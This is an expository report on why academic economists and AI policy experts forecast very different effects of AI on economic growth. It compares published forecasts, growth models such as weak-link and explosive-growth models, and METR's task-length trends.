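# Building consensus between AI policy experts and academic economists: obstacles and methods

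## Two groups of experts and the size of the gap between them

Academic economists and AI policy experts give very different forecasts of AI's effect on the economy. Economists who have published estimates mostly expect AI to add less than three percentage points to annual growth over the next decade, and several expect less than half a point. People who build AI systems, or work close to those who do, often expect ten points or more. The two groups also disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive and how it will affect jobs and inequality, though there are fewer published estimates on these questions.

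Governments set budgets, pensions and taxes years ahead, so they are in effect planning for either an AI boom or ordinary growth, even if they haven't deliberately chosen between them. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes the risks of planning for the wrong one. A government that borrows in expectation of a boom risks a debt crisis if the boom never comes. If it plans for ordinary growth and gets a boom instead, it may face mass job losses with an unemployment system built for much smaller ones.

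Since 2022, researchers have tried to narrow the gap through forecasting tournaments, workshops, published debates and joint research between opponents. Whether these methods have worked depends on who counts as an expert, how far apart the experts started and what kind of agreement they wanted.

### Who the experts are

The economists in this dispute work at universities and mostly study growth, labour markets or technological change. They draw on records of output and wages and the history of earlier technologies such as electricity and the computer, and they build mathematical models of how economies grow. AI policy experts work on the governance and effects of AI at think tanks, research institutes, AI companies and public bodies. They track what AI systems can do and how fast that is changing, and consider how governments should respond. Teddy Tawil of the Carnegie Endowment for International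 Peace, for instance, studies the economics and geopolitics of AI, and sorts the people who argue about AI and jobs into the alarmed, the patient and the excited.

Researchers draw the line between the groups in different places. For their survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) chose economists by their AI publications, conference talks and posts at leading departments, and kept policy researchers at American think tanks separate from the staff of AI companies. The economist Tom Cunningham, who collected published growth forecasts for 2025 to 2035 in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), calls his two groups "AI insiders" and "economists and institutionalists". The insiders are closer to the AI companies than the average think-tank researcher, and the institutionalists include central banks and international organisations. His collection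 therefore compares AI policy experts with academic economists only imperfectly, but nobody has assembled a fuller one.

Quite a few people belong to both groups. Cunningham did economic research at OpenAI and now works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Anton Korinek is a professor at the University of Virginia, on leave at the AI company Anthropic. He wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) for Anthropic's research institute with the growth economist Charles Jones and three others. With Ajay Agrawal and Erik Brynjolfsson, he also edited *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a volume of sixteen studies in which economists ask what happens once machines think as well as people do.

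An economist can take AI seriously without accepting the high growth forecasts. In Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, Alex Imas says he was a sceptic until late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could reason step by step. He came to think AI might be as big as the industrial revolution, or bigger. Yet in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10% within the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely, and treat 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline.

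### The terms, and what compounding does to them

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and GDP growth is the yearly percentage rise in that value after inflation. Rich countries have grown at around 2% a year for a long time. Small differences in the rate matter because growth compounds. An economy of size 100 that grows at rate *g* reaches 100 × (1 + *g*)^10 after ten years:

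| Annual growth | Size after ten years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 122 | 35 years |
| 4% | 148 | 18 years |
| 30% | 1,379 | under 3 years |

Compared with 2% annual growth, 4% leaves the economy about a fifth larger at the end of the decade, and 30% leaves it more than eleven times as large. Moll and Imas recommend that forecasters first decide how much richer people will be in fifteen years, then work out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich takes only 4.7% a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%, and another fifteen years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as they are now. Moll and Imas suspect that most people who used this method would end up with lower growth forecasts.

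Many economists forecast a part of GDP growth instead of the whole. The usual way to split it is:

GDP growth = TFP growth + (labour share × growth of labour) + (capital share × growth of capital)

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that remains after accounting for extra workers and machines. A bakery that sells more bread with the same bakers and ovens, by organising the night shift better, has raised its TFP. If labour grows by 0.5% a year, capital by 2.5% and TFP by 0.7%, and labour's share of income is 60%, GDP grows by 0.7 + 0.3 + 1.0 = 2%. Forecasts of AI's effect on TFP growth are usually lower than forecasts of the same AI's effect on growth in GDP or labour productivity (output per hour or per worker), because better technology also draws in investment. The OECD's economists, for example, expect AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American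 TFP growth, and 0.4 to 0.9 to labour productivity growth.

The labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, is about 60% in the United States. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues describe, AI makes GDP 32% higher by 2030 than it would otherwise have been, but the labour share falls to 45%. Workers as a group would then earn slightly less than they would without AI. If GDP without AI is 100, their income would be about 59 (45% of 132) instead of 60.

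Two more terms come from the AI side. Transformative AI means either AI that can do most of the work people do or AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. AI that could do every job but changed the economy little would meet only the first definition. The second makes it true by definition that transformative AI transforms the economy. Explosive growth is growth about ten times faster than today's. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) set the threshold at growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the GDP of all countries together, and many later writers have kept his figure.

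### Forecasts from 0.07 points to 30

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, is at the low end of Cunningham's collection. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania group that projects the effects of public policies, is close to him, as are economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's method with their own numbers and got a higher estimate. The bank Goldman Sachs is also higher. A scenario by Korinek and Donghyun Suh is at the top, along with GATE, a model from the research institute Epoch AI. Moll and Imas add two people from the AI industry, Anthropic head Dario Amodei and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

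| Forecaster | Figure | Measure | Place and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | +0.07 points a year | TFP | US, ten years |
| Penn Wharton | +0.15 points | productivity and GDP | US, to 2035 |
| IMF economists | +0.2 points | productivity | Europe, five years |
| OECD economists | +0.25 to 0.6 points | TFP | US, ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | +0.68 to 1.3 points | productivity | next ten years |
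| Goldman Sachs | +1.5 points | labour productivity | US, ten years after wide adoption |
| Amodei | 10–15% a year | total growth | no date given |
| Korinek and Suh | 18% a year | total growth of output | if AI can do all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI's GATE | 30% a year | total growth of gross world product | by 2035 |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% a year "and beyond" | total economic growth | the decade ahead |

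The rows measure different things. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points refer to American labour productivity; its economists put the gain in world GDP at 7% over ten years, or about 0.7 points a year. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, assumed that AI adds 1.5 points to annual productivity growth and calculated that GDP would be almost 30% higher after a decade. Cunningham lists that result as 2.5 points. Conversions of this kind can double or halve a figure, but they cannot account for a gap of about 400 to 1.

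A bigger difficulty is that the high numbers are often what a model produces under certain assumptions, while Acemoglu estimates what he thinks will happen. Korinek and Suh's 18% assumes that machines take over all work within two decades, and they did not say how likely that is. GATE's 30% comes from the model's default settings, and its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not expect average growth of 30% in the United States over the next ten years. Cunningham lists both figures as extra growth, but they are total growth rates, so each overstates the extra growth by two or three percentage points.

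News reports also present scenarios as forecasts. Speaking in Bangkok in October 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark cited an internal model in which American GDP rises from $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, a number he admitted sounds "very outlandish". The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) presented it as a forecast. The figure looks like the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, since $30 trillion growing at 2% a year for five years, plus a further 32% from AI, comes to about $44 trillion. Their paper gives no probability for that scenario, and in its modest scenario, AI raises GDP by only 1.6% by 2030.

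Economists also disagree a good deal among themselves. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that Aghion and Bunel use the same formula for TFP as Acemoglu, yet their median result is nearly ten times his. Even so, the two groups' forecasts in Cunningham's chart barely overlap. According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), almost all economists forecast below 3 points a year, while almost all insiders forecast well above that. A speaker on an Epoch AI podcast joked that economists would think him insane for expecting 10% growth by 2035, and that AI people would too, because the number was so low.

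Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of GATE who runs the AI start-up Mechanize, drew an even wider contrast in a seminar on 27 October 2025, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) announced as *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*. According to almamater.at's report of the talk, he cited a survey in which leading growth economists expected growth of around 2% a year for the coming century, most of them with a 90% confidence interval of 1% to 4%. He contrasted them with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who gives a 40% chance to a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star that captures most of its energy, by 2040. An economy growing at 1% to 4% a year could not come close to building one by then.

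The comparison is a little unfair, since it sets the typical answer of a surveyed group against the answers of individuals Besiroglu chose himself. But he also gave an argument for the high side that an economist can check. A data-centre chip costs about $50,000 and performs roughly as many operations per second as a human brain. The argument depends on software someday using the chip as efficiently as the brain uses its neurons. If it did, the chip could earn back its price within a year and pay for a second one, and productive capacity would double annually. Besiroglu thought economists hold back because they extrapolate from the steady growth since 1945, distrust models of abilities nobody has yet observed, and are used to asking what happens when an existing technology gets cheaper rather than what a new kind of worker would do.

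### What would count as consensus

Agreement between the two groups can mean four different things, and a method that produces one may not help produce the others.

The most obvious form of consensus is a shared forecast, where everyone gives about the same number for growth in 2035, all things considered. By this standard, the typical members of the two groups may be closer than the table suggests. When Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company staff and AI policy researchers about growth around 2030, the median answer in each group was 2.5% a year. People who publish forecasts are probably further apart than their colleagues.

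Two experts can also forecast the same growth rate while disagreeing widely about how likely very capable AI is and how much it would raise growth. For example, an economist might think such AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and would lift growth from 2% to 3%. Her forecast is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5%. A policy researcher who gives such AI a 5% chance, but expects 12% growth if it comes, also forecasts 2.5% (0.05 × 12 + 0.95 × 2).

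Some researchers aim for agreement on a conditional forecast, which answers the question "what happens if AI can do a given task by a given date?" Two people can share such a forecast and still disagree about whether the condition will be met. Cunningham believes that most of the gap between the two groups comes from disagreement about how fast AI will progress, rather than about what would follow. Survey evidence bears on whether he is right.

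A more modest aim is an agreed list of cruxes, questions whose answers would change somebody's mind about the larger dispute. Besiroglu ended his talk by asking what evidence would move economists. AI Frontiers offers three candidates, each with data to watch:

- Can AI do work that depends heavily on context, such as nursing or teaching? Watch whether wage gaps between occupations narrow.
- Will regulation and liability hold back its use? Watch adoption in health care.
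- Can AI automate research? Watch whether scientific output starts to grow with computing power instead of with the number of scientists.

These cruxes come from only one commentator, though. The two sides have agreed on a list only when people from both have said beforehand which answers would change their minds, and by how much.

Finally, people can support the same policies despite different forecasts. In July 2026 Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham organised a short statement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), which warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Acemoglu backed it, although Korinek's scenario is some 250 times as high as his estimate. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) soon reported nearly 2,000 signatories, from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right. They could all sign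 partly because the text, which Fortune (2026) printed, asks for research and for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" but names no tax, programme or law.

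## How economic growth models turn the same AI into different forecasts

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calculates that American GDP would rise by about 2% or less if AI could do all the work that now goes into making software, instantly and at no cost. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, growth accelerates so fast that output becomes infinite within six years.

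Both teams use standard growth theory. Their answers differ because Jones and Tonetti, in their calculation, treat software as one product among many, worth about 2% of GDP, while Davidson and colleagues treat it as a means of making discoveries, some of which lead to better software.

Economists have three main ways to model AI's effect on growth. They can add up cost savings task by task, estimate how much the tasks AI can't do limit growth, or examine what happens when AI does research.

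### Adding up the savings

If a firm spends 5% of its budget on bookkeeping, and bookkeeping becomes 20% cheaper, the firm's costs fall by 5% × 20% = 1%. By a result called Hulten's theorem, the same sum works for a whole economy as long as the changes are small. The gain in TFP is the share of the economy affected times the average saving there. Acemoglu built his forecast on this theorem in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), and Aghion and Bunel reused his formula. MIT Stone Center sets out the inputs side by side:

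| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years (the product) | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Acemoglu calculates 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066. He gave a shorter version in Fortune (2024), writing that AI will meaningfully affect about 4.6% of tasks (20% × 23%) and save businesses about 14% on them (27% × 53.5%).

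Aghion and Bunel got a result ten times as high as Acemoglu's without any outlandish assumptions, because they chose a higher value for every input and the differences multiplied. The inputs are also hard to estimate. Acemoglu, for example, left out most of what AI might do for doctors because he thought help with diagnosis and prescriptions would need much more reliable models. He based his estimate of cost savings on studies of AI tools that already existed, so he in effect held AI's abilities fixed.

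The same formula can also give a high forecast. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI affects half of all tasks, automates 60% of the instances of each, and cuts the cost of an instance by 55%. Their version of the formula measures that cut in logarithms, as 0.8. With a labour share of 60%, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 14.4% in six years, close to the 13.4% from their full model. Their modest scenario gives 0.7%, about what Acemoglu expects in ten years.

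However, the method counts only a one-off saving and ignores any discoveries AI might lead to. It also keeps each task's weight in the economy fixed. This hardly matters if AI makes 5% of tasks somewhat cheaper, but if it made half of all work nearly free, people would spend their money very differently and the old weights would be wrong.

### Weak links

How the weights change depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Take a clinic that does two equally important things, diagnosis and nursing. Call the amount of diagnosis *a*, the amount of nursing *b* and the clinic's output *Y*:

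Y = [½ × a^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × b^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The clinic starts with *a* = *b* = 1, so *Y* = 1. With σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 2ab/(a + b). With σ = 2, it becomes Y = (½√a + ½√b)². Now let AI make diagnosis almost free, so that *a* rises while *b* stays at 1:

| Amount of diagnosis | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 4.3 |
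| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.35 | 2.00 | 250,500 |

With σ = 0.5, output can at most double, because patients still need nursing and the supply of nursing hasn't grown. With σ = 2, diagnosis can substitute for nursing, and output rises without limit. The threshold is σ = 1, below which tasks are complements and a task that stays scarce limits total output.

The example also assumes that the staff who used to make diagnoses do no other work. If they retrained as nurses and doubled the amount of nursing, output could reach 4, twice the previous ceiling, but could not go higher.

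For a whole economy, Jones and Tonetti write the gain from making some tasks free as

output after ÷ output before = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where *s* is the share of GDP that those tasks account for. Software has a share of about 2%, which gives a gain of 2% if σ = 0.5 and 0.9% if σ = 0.3. All the work that people could do remotely at a computer accounts for roughly a third of GDP. Making it free would raise GDP by just under a fifth if σ = 0.3, by half if σ = 0.5, and to more than three times its old level if σ = 0.75. These sums, too, leave out whatever the displaced workers go on to do, so they understate the gain.

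At σ = 0.5 and a small *s*, the gain is about equal to *s*, which is also what Acemoglu's multiplication gives for a cost saving of 100%. So his method doesn't give an especially low estimate for very capable AI. If σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, his method overestimates the gain.

Jones and Tonetti have two reasons for choosing 0.3 for σ. First, the studies they cite put the elasticity that measures how easily firms replace workers with machines between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model this elasticity is an upper limit for σ. Second, a chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to information technology fell from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0%. If computing had been a good substitute for other things, firms would have spent a growing share on it. But this second piece of evidence comes from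 computers that could do few of the things people do, so it may be a poor guide to machines that can do most of them.

### How fast the weak links disappear

The discussion so far has assumed that machines do a fixed set of tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's full model, either people or machines can do a task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A task becomes automated when machines improve enough to do it more cheaply than people.

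The paper finds that since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Most productivity growth therefore came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the later growth in American business TFP would not have happened.

These results depend on knowing which tasks machines did in each year, and no statistics agency collects that data. In what they call a "heroic measurement", Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. By this count, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people in the business sector falls from 3.6 percentage points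 a year to 0.1.

In the model's projections, research improves both machines and people. If machines keep improving at their past rate, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in this scenario becomes infinite before 2060, which only means that the equations stop making sense around then.

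Both simulations assume that people's share of tasks eventually shrinks to nothing. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. If machines keep improving at their past rate, the paths with and without permanent human tasks look the same for 75 years, so economists couldn't tell from the next few decades of growth data which path the economy is on.

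Whether growth explodes in this model depends on a number that the authors call Φ (phi). If it is above 1, each round of growth produces a bigger one. Using figures from the start of the simulation, they approximate it as

Φ ≈ (rate at which people improve + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of output

The automation rate is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If the past continues, it is 1.7%, which makes Φ equal to (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1, so even the ordinary economy is very near the threshold. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3 and the other inputs stayed the same, Φ would be 1.3 and growth would eventually explode, without any break from historical patterns. With the computer industry's automation rate of 4%, Φ is about 2, but the explosion is still 23 years away in a simplified equation without weak links and about 40 years away in the full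 model.

### What the weak-link model leaves out

Economists who use this model and people who expect AI to bring a boom often talk past each other. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes this to the model's contents, which a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised. He read an earlier draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper, but his points also apply to the later one.

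Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas that improves every task by a fixed rule. Coey argues that in practice, firms have most reason to research whichever task is the bottleneck. The model also can't show AI speeding up its own improvement, because it doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas. Its numbers come from decades in which AI did hardly any research. If AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work or choose better experiments, the old relation between research spending and discovery would no longer hold.

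His other two points concern labour. People are the slow-growing input in the model, so Coey would add digital workers, meaning AI systems that firms could buy in any number and use wherever people are scarce. He would also let people and machines do a task together, whereas Jones and Tonetti treat them as alternatives. For example, a nurse with a good AI assistant might see more patients, which would ease the bottleneck even if the task still needed a nurse.

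All of these changes would probably raise the growth forecast, though Coey doesn't estimate by how much and admits that proposing extensions is much easier than building them. Jones and Tonetti already allow machines to become good enough to do any task, so a digital worker is a machine that becomes good at many of the remaining tasks at once. Coey's disagreement with them is therefore mainly about speed. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, makes the same complaint more bluntly in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of the version he discusses, because he thinks automation will come earlier.

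*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models how bottlenecks might remove themselves. When people do a task, they produce data, such as call transcripts or case files, that AI companies can use to train systems for that task. If nursing holds a clinic back, the clinic puts more resources into nursing, which produces more data about nursing and so helps to automate it.

In this model, machines eventually do all tasks if σ ≤ 1/η, where η (eta) measures how strongly extra data improves the machines. For example, if doubling the data makes a machine 41% more productive, η is 0.5 and the condition holds for any σ up to 2. When extra data brings diminishing returns, η is below 1, so every σ below 1 meets the condition. A low σ therefore ensures that machines eventually do all tasks in this model, whereas it slows growth in Jones and Tonetti's.

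It takes them a long time, however. Without new investment in machines, people's share of tasks falls along a power law, a curve that flattens over time. On the simplest such curve, if the share took ten years to fall to 10%, it would take another ninety to reach 1%. Once Farboodi and colleagues add investment, growth explodes within a finite time, while wages stop rising because workers have trained their own replacements. They don't say when any of this would happen. The model also depends on work leaving usable records, which is more plausible for a call centre than for a nursery. Still, it shows that a task that is a bottleneck today can produce the records used to automate it later, so a list of things AI can't yet do is weak evidence about long-run growth.

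### When AI does the research

Economists call anything that raises TFP an idea, whether it's a new battery or a better route for delivery vans. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, asked what would happen if machines produced ideas as well as goods. They found that growth could explode if machines did all of both kinds of work, and that bottlenecks could prevent this. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, and before them Philip Trammell and Korinek, found that explosive growth is a common result in standard models once AI can replace human labour. Erdil and Besiroglu's version starts with an equation for ideas:

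growth rate of A = c × I^λ ÷ A^φ

*A* is TFP, the stock of ideas, and *I* is the resources that go into research. The exponent λ measures how much the pace of discovery rises when research gets more resources. It is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent φ measures how much harder ideas become to find as people use up the easy ones, and *c* is a constant.

When ideas grow at a steady rate, I^λ rises as fast as A^φ, so the stock of ideas (A) grows λ/φ times as fast as research resources (I). Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated this ratio at about 0.32 for American total factor productivity, so 10% more resources eventually produce about 3.2% more ideas.

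Erdil and Besiroglu combine this with an equation for output, Y = A × K^β. *K* is everything that investment can increase, and β (beta) is the percentage by which output rises when *K* rises by 1%. Suppose that *K* and research resources both grow by 10%.

In an economy that needs human workers, investment can add machines but not people, and β is about 0.4, capital's share of income. Output rises by 3.2% from better ideas and 4% from extra machines, or 7.2% in all. That is less than the 10% that started the round, so the next round is smaller and the feedback dies out. If AI can do everything people do, firms can buy labour just as they buy machines, and β is about 1. Output then rises by 3.2% + 10% = 13.2%, and the next round is bigger. In general, growth accelerates when

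λ/φ + β > 1

With λ/φ at 0.32, β only has to exceed 0.68, so investment would not have to produce every input the economy needs. Land and other inputs in fixed supply could still matter to some extent.

Jones and Tonetti also rely on Bloom's work, and the values they use (λ = 1 and, in their notation, φ = −2) give a ratio of one third. So those who expect an explosion and those who expect a slow acceleration nearly agree on the returns to research. They disagree about how soon β will rise towards 1, meaning how soon machines will be able to do the remaining human work. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) applies the weak-link argument to research itself: computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

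#### Digital workers without new ideas

Growth could also explode without any new ideas, if AI workers were cheap enough. That machines can do all the work isn't sufficient. In an economy run entirely by machines,

growth = share of output invested × output per dollar of capital − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti assume that the United States invests 20% of GDP each year, has capital worth 2.5 years of GDP, and loses 5% of that capital to wear each year. Each dollar of capital then yields 40 cents of output a year, and growth is 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05 = 3%. For growth to reach 30%, each dollar of capital would have to yield $1.75 a year.

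Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could raise growth above 30% a year. They calculate that this happens if an AI system that does the work of one person costs no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output invested. They estimate the cost at $15,000, based on the price of computing and an estimate of how much computation a brain does. At that price, the required investment rate is about 20%, roughly what Western countries have managed in the past. But the required rate rises to 46% if the system costs $50,000, the price of the chip in Besiroglu's 2025 talk. They also assume that depreciation is far below 30% a year, but chips that lasted only four years would lose about 25% of their value each year. Like the talk, the calculation depends on software as efficient as the brain.

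Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine counterarguments to explosive growth, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and a preference for things made by people. They object that many of these aren't quantified, so it is unclear whether a bottleneck would limit growth to 5% or to 50%. They think regulation could restrict growth, but generally only if countries coordinated for a long time. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warn against placing much confidence in that estimate.

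The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that rich countries struggle to sustain even 3% growth a year, so much higher rates are doubtful. This is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't refute the model, because nobody in those countries could buy extra workers.

#### How long each round takes

The feedback also takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines how long AI takes to go once around the loop, from a better system to the research it does to a still better system, which the paper calls the generation time. Growth can reach infinity at some date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before then. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years, and the explosion happens at the end of the second year. If every round takes at least a month,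 at most 24 fit into two years, and output stays finite.

Growth could still be faster than exponential under these conditions, and the difference might not matter much to a finance ministry, but it matters for models that end in a singularity, such as the simulation by Davidson and colleagues. They find that growth explodes if two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The first is that discoveries in one field help research in others, and the second is that higher output pays for more research. They base the simulation's pace on recent trends in AI progress, and report that bottlenecks don't change the result as long as automation spreads fast enough. In practice, somebody has to train each new model, run its experiments and build the chips for the next one. If that keeps the rounds from getting much shorter, six years is too soon for a singularity,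 even if everything else in the simulation is right.

### Explosive capabilities, growth of 4–5%

Moll and Imas accept nearly all of the argument for an AI-driven economic boom. They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way and will continue. They also accept that double-digit growth is possible in theory, and show that a standard undergraduate growth model produces it with reasonable-looking numbers. But they don't expect such growth in the next 10 to 15 years, because they think it would require five conditions to hold together.

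AI would have to automate work quickly and throughout the economy, including jobs that are hard to specify, and people would have to keep spending heavily on what it produces. The spending condition is the weak-link argument applied to demand. GDP weights each product by what people spend on it. Doubling the output of something that accounts for 20% of spending adds about 20% to GDP, but if it gets so cheap that its share falls to 5%, the next doubling adds only about 5%. The rest of the money goes to care, housing and other things that AI can't make cheap.

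The extra output would also need buyers, and firms would have to invest to produce it. Firms have at least begun to invest. According to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, the five largest operators of data centres invested about $380 billion in 2025, and one estimate is that they will invest $1.09 trillion in 2027, about 19% of all private fixed investment in the United States. This spending reflects the companies' expectations, which may be wrong.

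Finally, AI-assisted cyberattacks would have to do no serious economic damage, and AI would have to automate research so thoroughly that technology grows explosively.

The five conditions aren't independent. AI that automated research would probably also help to automate messy jobs, and firms would invest more if it did. Treating the conditions as independent can therefore make a long list of them look less likely to hold than it is. If each had a 70% chance, for example, the probability of all five would come out at only 17%. It also isn't clear that all five are necessary. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation with digital workers, growth passes 30% with no technological progress. The argument is more convincing for the next decade than for the long run, and Moll and Imas apply it only to the next decade. They say they won't argue about 2080 or 2100, and they have bet that American growth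 per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

Growth may also be higher than the statistics show. Moll and Imas mention that GDP may not fully capture how much better off AI makes people. Isabel Juniewicz, Phil Trammell and two colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that official figures understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points, because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028. An error that large would matter a great deal when choosing between growth forecasts of 3% and 5%, but hardly at all when choosing between 5% and 30%.

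### The numbers that separate the forecasts

A handful of parameters accounts for most of the distance between the models:

| Parameter | Value with slower growth | Value with faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI takes over | 4.6% of tasks in ten years (Acemoglu) | almost half of cognitive work by 2030 (Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario) |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | about 0.6 (GATE) |
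| Tasks that always need people | 3% (Jones and Tonetti, one of three cases) | none |
| Payoff of research, λ/φ | one third (Jones and Tonetti) | 0.32 (Erdil and Besiroglu) |
| Cost of an AI worker | $50,000, so that 30% growth needs 46% of output invested | $15,000, so that it needs 20% (Erdil and Besiroglu) |
| Time for one round of AI improvement | stays above some minimum | shrinks towards zero |

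Both sides assume the same returns to research. Even σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, differs less than one might expect. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) presents the GATE model as a bridge between economists and AI practitioners. GATE also treats tasks as complements, yet its growth rate still passes 30% a year once AI does roughly 50–70% of tasks. Serious models of explosive growth require machines to take over most tasks soon, but few require tasks to be good substitutes for each other.

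Growth models also differ in what they count as a task. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines already do 81% of tasks, because their list consists of tasks that have needed doing since at least 1950, such as tilling soil or painting cars. GATE starts from the work people do now. An economist and an AI researcher who both expect machines to do "80% of tasks" may therefore be predicting very different economies.

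The pace of automation is mostly an outside input to these models. Acemoglu took it from studies of early AI tools, Jones and Tonetti from seventy years of industrial history, and Davidson and colleagues from recent trends in AI progress.

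## Different assumptions about how fast AI improves and spreads

AI researchers usually estimate the pace of automation from trends in what AI systems can do, or from the computing power behind them. Economists usually start from earlier technologies, which took decades to change how people worked. The date when AI becomes transformative depends on both how fast the systems improve and how fast people put them to use. AI researchers have better data on improvement, while economists have better data on adoption.

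### Trends in task length

The trend that AI researchers cite most comes from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put together 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people doing them. Picking which of four files probably contains a password takes a few seconds, writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. The researchers then gave the tasks to 13 AI models and fitted a curve for each, showing how its chance of success falls as the human time rises. A model's time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though it usually finishes them much sooner.

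In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. To reach a working month (167 hours), the horizon would have to grow 200-fold, which is 7.6 doublings and would take until autumn 2029 at that pace. Kwa and colleagues estimated that it would reach a month between late 2028 and early 2031. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working month in late 2027.

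Other researchers have checked the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that AI models have nearly as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with half-hour ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the growth between GPT-4 (4 minutes) and OpenAI's o1 (40 minutes) less impressive than it looks, but not the growth since then. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

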